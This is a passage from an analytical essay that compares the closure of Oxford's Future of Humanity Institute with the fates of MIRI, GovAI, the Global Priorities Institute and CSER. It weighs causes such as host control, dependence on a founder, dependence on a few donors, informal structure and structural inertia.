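Sandberg writes that FHI gave little weight to plans, processes and hierarchy. Most of its meetings were for discussing ideas, and very few were about how to run the institute. When funding arrived, people could set up their own groups inside FHI with wide autonomy.

Informal coordination works well when everyone can talk to everyone else. In its first years FHI had four researchers, including Bostrom. Four people form only six pairs, while forty form 780. At that size, a director can't keep track of everyone's work by chatting in the kitchen, and an administrator in the Faculty can't know whom to ask about a visa or a phone bill.

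Sandberg thinks FHI needed more structure as it grew and "somewhat failed" to add it without creating bureaucracy. He still recommends tolerance for eccentrics and few planning meetings, so he doesn't think FHI should have copied a normal department. FHI's largest offshoot also came from its willingness to let people build their own teams.

FHI's informality probably contributed to the conflict with the Faculty, but it is hard to tell how much. Better organisation would have prevented some of the irritations, such as the forgotten SIM card, but it would not have given FHI the power to appoint anyone.

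We know less about how MIRI organised its research. It had a board and a chief operating officer, and nobody there has blamed informality for the failure of 2020. Soares acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky might have carried out the plan badly, so poor organisation could have played a part.

### A mission that rests on one judgement

MIRI's technical research made sense only if it had a reasonable chance of succeeding before someone built a dangerous AI. That chance could fall even if the research went as planned, because others could build such an AI sooner than expected.

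Suppose a programme needs 20 years, and dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. If forecasters put the median arrival 30 years away, the programme has about a 63% chance of finishing first. If they then move the median to nine years, the figure from MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers, the chance drops to about 21%. The new forecast lowers the value of everyone's work on the programme at once, however skilled they are.

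FHI was much less exposed to this problem. According to Sandberg's list of its official goals, it was pursuing "big picture questions for humanity" in 2007 and exploring how to ensure "a long flourishing future" in 2017. Goals this broad let FHI change its mind about a topic and keep its staff. Around 2010 its staff concluded that human enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. They finished their work on cognitive enhancement, which had been one of FHI's main projects, and most of the institute moved on to other topics.

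MIRI's move into policy has not removed this weakness. The governance team's jobs now depend on MIRI's leaders continuing to believe that an international halt is the best remaining hope, although Bourgon himself wrote that efforts to achieve one were very unlikely to succeed. If the leaders decide that governments will never agree, or that another plan is more promising, the governance researchers could end up in the same position as the mathematicians in early 2024.

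A narrow mission also has advantages, because donors know what they are paying for and staff can concentrate on one problem. MIRI deserves credit for acting on its conclusions. Its employees would have had more security if it had kept funding research its leaders no longer believed in, but that would have been less honest with donors.

### Why changing the core is dangerous

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of such changes in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that organisations survive partly because others can rely on them to do the same work to the same standard every year and to account for what they did. The routines that make this possible also make organisations slow to change, which Hannan and Freeman called structural inertia.

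They thought that changes to an organisation's core were much riskier than other changes. The core consists of the organisation's stated mission, system of authority, basic way of working and the public it serves. When an organisation changes its core, its old routines lose much of their value, and for a while it is almost as likely to fail as a new organisation.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the idea on about a thousand Finnish newspapers in *Resetting the Clock* (1993). They found that newspapers were more likely to fail soon after a major change, and that this added risk fell with time. Organisations often change because they are already in trouble, which tests like this have to account for.

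MIRI changed every part of its core within a few years. It put policy and communication ahead of research, appointed a new chief executive, hired writers and policy researchers, and began addressing legislators and the general public. Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that these changes raised its risk of closing.

MIRI is still open in October 2026, but its survival hardly counts against the theory. If the change of strategy had doubled its risk of closing from 5% to 10% a year, it would still have had a 73% chance of surviving three years, compared with 86% without the change. MIRI also had savings to fund it while it learned its new work. It kept its central belief, that misaligned AI would probably kill everyone, which may have helped it keep some of its old donors.

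The theory also gives a reason to view Oxford's rules more sympathetically. In his 2018 poem, Bostrom made fun of the university's thousand rules and its horror of "the setting of a precedent". If Hannan and Freeman are right, such rules are part of the reason Oxford has lasted so long. FHI disliked these procedures but benefited from the reputation for reliability that they helped Oxford earn.

Resource dependence theory suggests that FHI was at risk if it stayed in the university, because the Faculty controlled appointments. Leaving was also risky according to structural inertia theory, because a spin-out changes an institute's employer, legal form and system of authority all at once. FHI's governance team did survive after leaving.

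### The team that left

Sandberg writes that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. GovAI gave a different reason at the time, in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on him holding both, so GovAI decided to become independent.

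The two accounts are compatible, since frustration with Oxford may have made leaving attractive while Dafoe's new job determined when it happened. GovAI also said it had already considered setting up a nonprofit, mainly to have much less administrative work and to expand its activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI had a reason to be tactful about Oxford, because several people it wanted to involve, including Ord, still needed the university's approval to take part.

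GovAI replaced its leader at the same time. Ben Garfinkel, who had been there for five years, became acting director, and Dafoe became president. Garfinkel wrote that managing these changes was GovAI's main priority for the year and took several months. GovAI also set up an advisory board. It outlived FHI and lists publications in *Science* and at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

GovAI's survival supports the view that control by a host was one of FHI's main weaknesses. It is also evidence that an institute can survive with few donors. According to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an article on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI almost $3 million by July 2022, about four-fifths of the money listed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds about $170,000.

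However, GovAI had advantages that the rest of FHI lacked. Governments and AI companies were becoming interested in its subject, and it had less to lose by leaving Oxford because its network already extended far beyond it. A group of philosophers studying the distant future might have found the move much harder.

### The institute that stayed

In November 2024 Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had survived the same Faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed too about eight months later, and neither it nor Oxford seems to have publicly explained why.

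Until then, GPI was the closest comparison to FHI. It had the same host, the same main funder and, later, the same building. Open Philanthropy gave it £2,065,000 for operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, and later added £2,395,000 through the foundation and the university.

Yet GPI continued hiring when FHI could not. It replaced its founding director, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, with the economist Eva Vivalt, who wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job. The Faculty was therefore willing to host an institute with similar interests and funding, which suggests that something about FHI itself was part of the problem.

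Ough describes GPI as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. It held 20 academic workshops, ran memorial lectures for the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, and prepared young economists for doctoral programmes at universities such as Stanford and MIT. Most of this is normal academic work for a philosophy department.

How much we can learn about FHI from GPI's closure depends on who decided to close GPI, which we can't tell. If the Faculty did, even a conventional institute with a replaceable director was not safe there for long. If GPI's donors or leaders did, we learn little about the Faculty. GPI is therefore good evidence that the Faculty treated the two institutes differently from 2021 to 2024, but poor evidence about what keeps an institute open in the long run.

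### A university host that has lasted

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has worked on many of FHI's subjects inside a university since 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director. CSER writes that its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015 and that it then grew to a full-time team of fourteen, about a third of FHI's peak size.

CSER is still open. In a May 2026 news item, the University of Cambridge introduced S.M. Amadae as the centre's new director.

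Since 2023, CSER has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which supports research and teaching and houses two other research centres, both of which study artificial intelligence. Cambridge created the institute for work across disciplines, whereas FHI had to ask a philosophy department to employ lawyers, engineers and biologists.

CSER also has at least one conventional academic post. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists among the members an assistant professor who works on global risk and health security. Someone in such a post can teach and sit on committees, which gives the university more reasons to value the centre.

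All this may have made CSER easier to host, but it still depends on Cambridge, which could presumably refuse to appoint people or close the centre, as Oxford did with FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also had less freedom there than Bostrom had at FHI, so the better relationship may have meant giving up some unusual research.

### The causes compared

| | FHI | MIRI | GovAI since 2021 | GPI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
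| Host controls hiring and spending | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Dependence on a founder | Yes | Yes, for its research priorities | Less, since it changed director | Less, since it changed director | Less, since it changed director |
| Dependence on few donors | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least until 2022 | Probably | Not known |
| Structure too informal for its size | Yes | No clear evidence | Not known | Not known | Not known |
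| Short contracts | Yes | No clear evidence | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Mission rests on one judgement | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Outcome | Closed in 2024 | Open, but ended its main research team | Open | Closed in 2025 | Open |

GovAI's mission entry is "partly" because its work assumes that AI will be important enough to need special rules, but not that any one technical or political plan will succeed.

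Five institutes are too few to establish which of these causes matter. Six causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and five institutes can cover at most five of them. The entries are also rough, because dependence on a founder or a donor is a matter of degree. All five institutes also became well known. Others may have had the same weaknesses and prospered, or closed before anybody wrote about them.

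Events inside each institute are better evidence than the comparison. The freeze and the expiring contracts emptied FHI step by step, and MIRI itself linked the end of its agent foundations team to its leaders' loss of confidence. The effects of FHI's informality and its dependence on Bostrom are less certain, because they probably worked by changing the Faculty's attitude, which Oxford hasn't explained.

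### What independence costs

Because MIRI is independent, it avoided the problem that closed FHI, but it has to pay for services that a university usually shares among many departments. It planned to spend almost a third of its 2026 budget on operations. Administration is not always cheaper inside a university, though. GovAI expected it to cost less outside one, and FHI's administrators worked nights and weekends to make up for Oxford's slow procedures.

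An independent institute also needs larger savings. MIRI tries to keep enough to cover two years of spending, about $16 million at its present size. The 2018 award could have supported FHI at about £4.5 million a year. If FHI had left Oxford with that budget and followed MIRI's rule, it would have needed £9 million in reserve, about two-thirds of the award. Spending any of that reserve on research would have left FHI less protected.

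Universities also have rules that protect an institute's credibility. When GovAI announced its plans, a reader asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies fairly if one of its leaders worked for DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of related decisions. It also planned a board on which no single sector, whether industry, government or academia, would have a majority, and it later published its rules. Oxford had refused to let Dafoe work for both the university and DeepMind to avoid the same conflict, and lost a successful research group as a result.

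Independence can make researchers less secure. A professor with a permanent post can keep working on an idea after the rest of the department loses interest. MIRI's mathematicians didn't have that protection when their leaders changed their minds. FHI's researchers mostly lacked it too, even though FHI was part of a university, because universities give this security only to permanent employees. MIRI could also keep its results private for years, whereas a university department would probably have pressed its researchers to publish and exposed them to more criticism.

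In the EA Forum discussion of FHI's closure, one commenter asked when it is worth limiting an institute's activities to keep a university happy. The answer for FHI probably changed over time. In 2005 Bostrom had a strange subject and money for three years, and the Oxford name helped people take him seriously. By 2018 he had written a bestseller and found a donor willing to give more than £13 million, so FHI needed Oxford's reputation much less. But it depended more than ever on the university's permission to hire.
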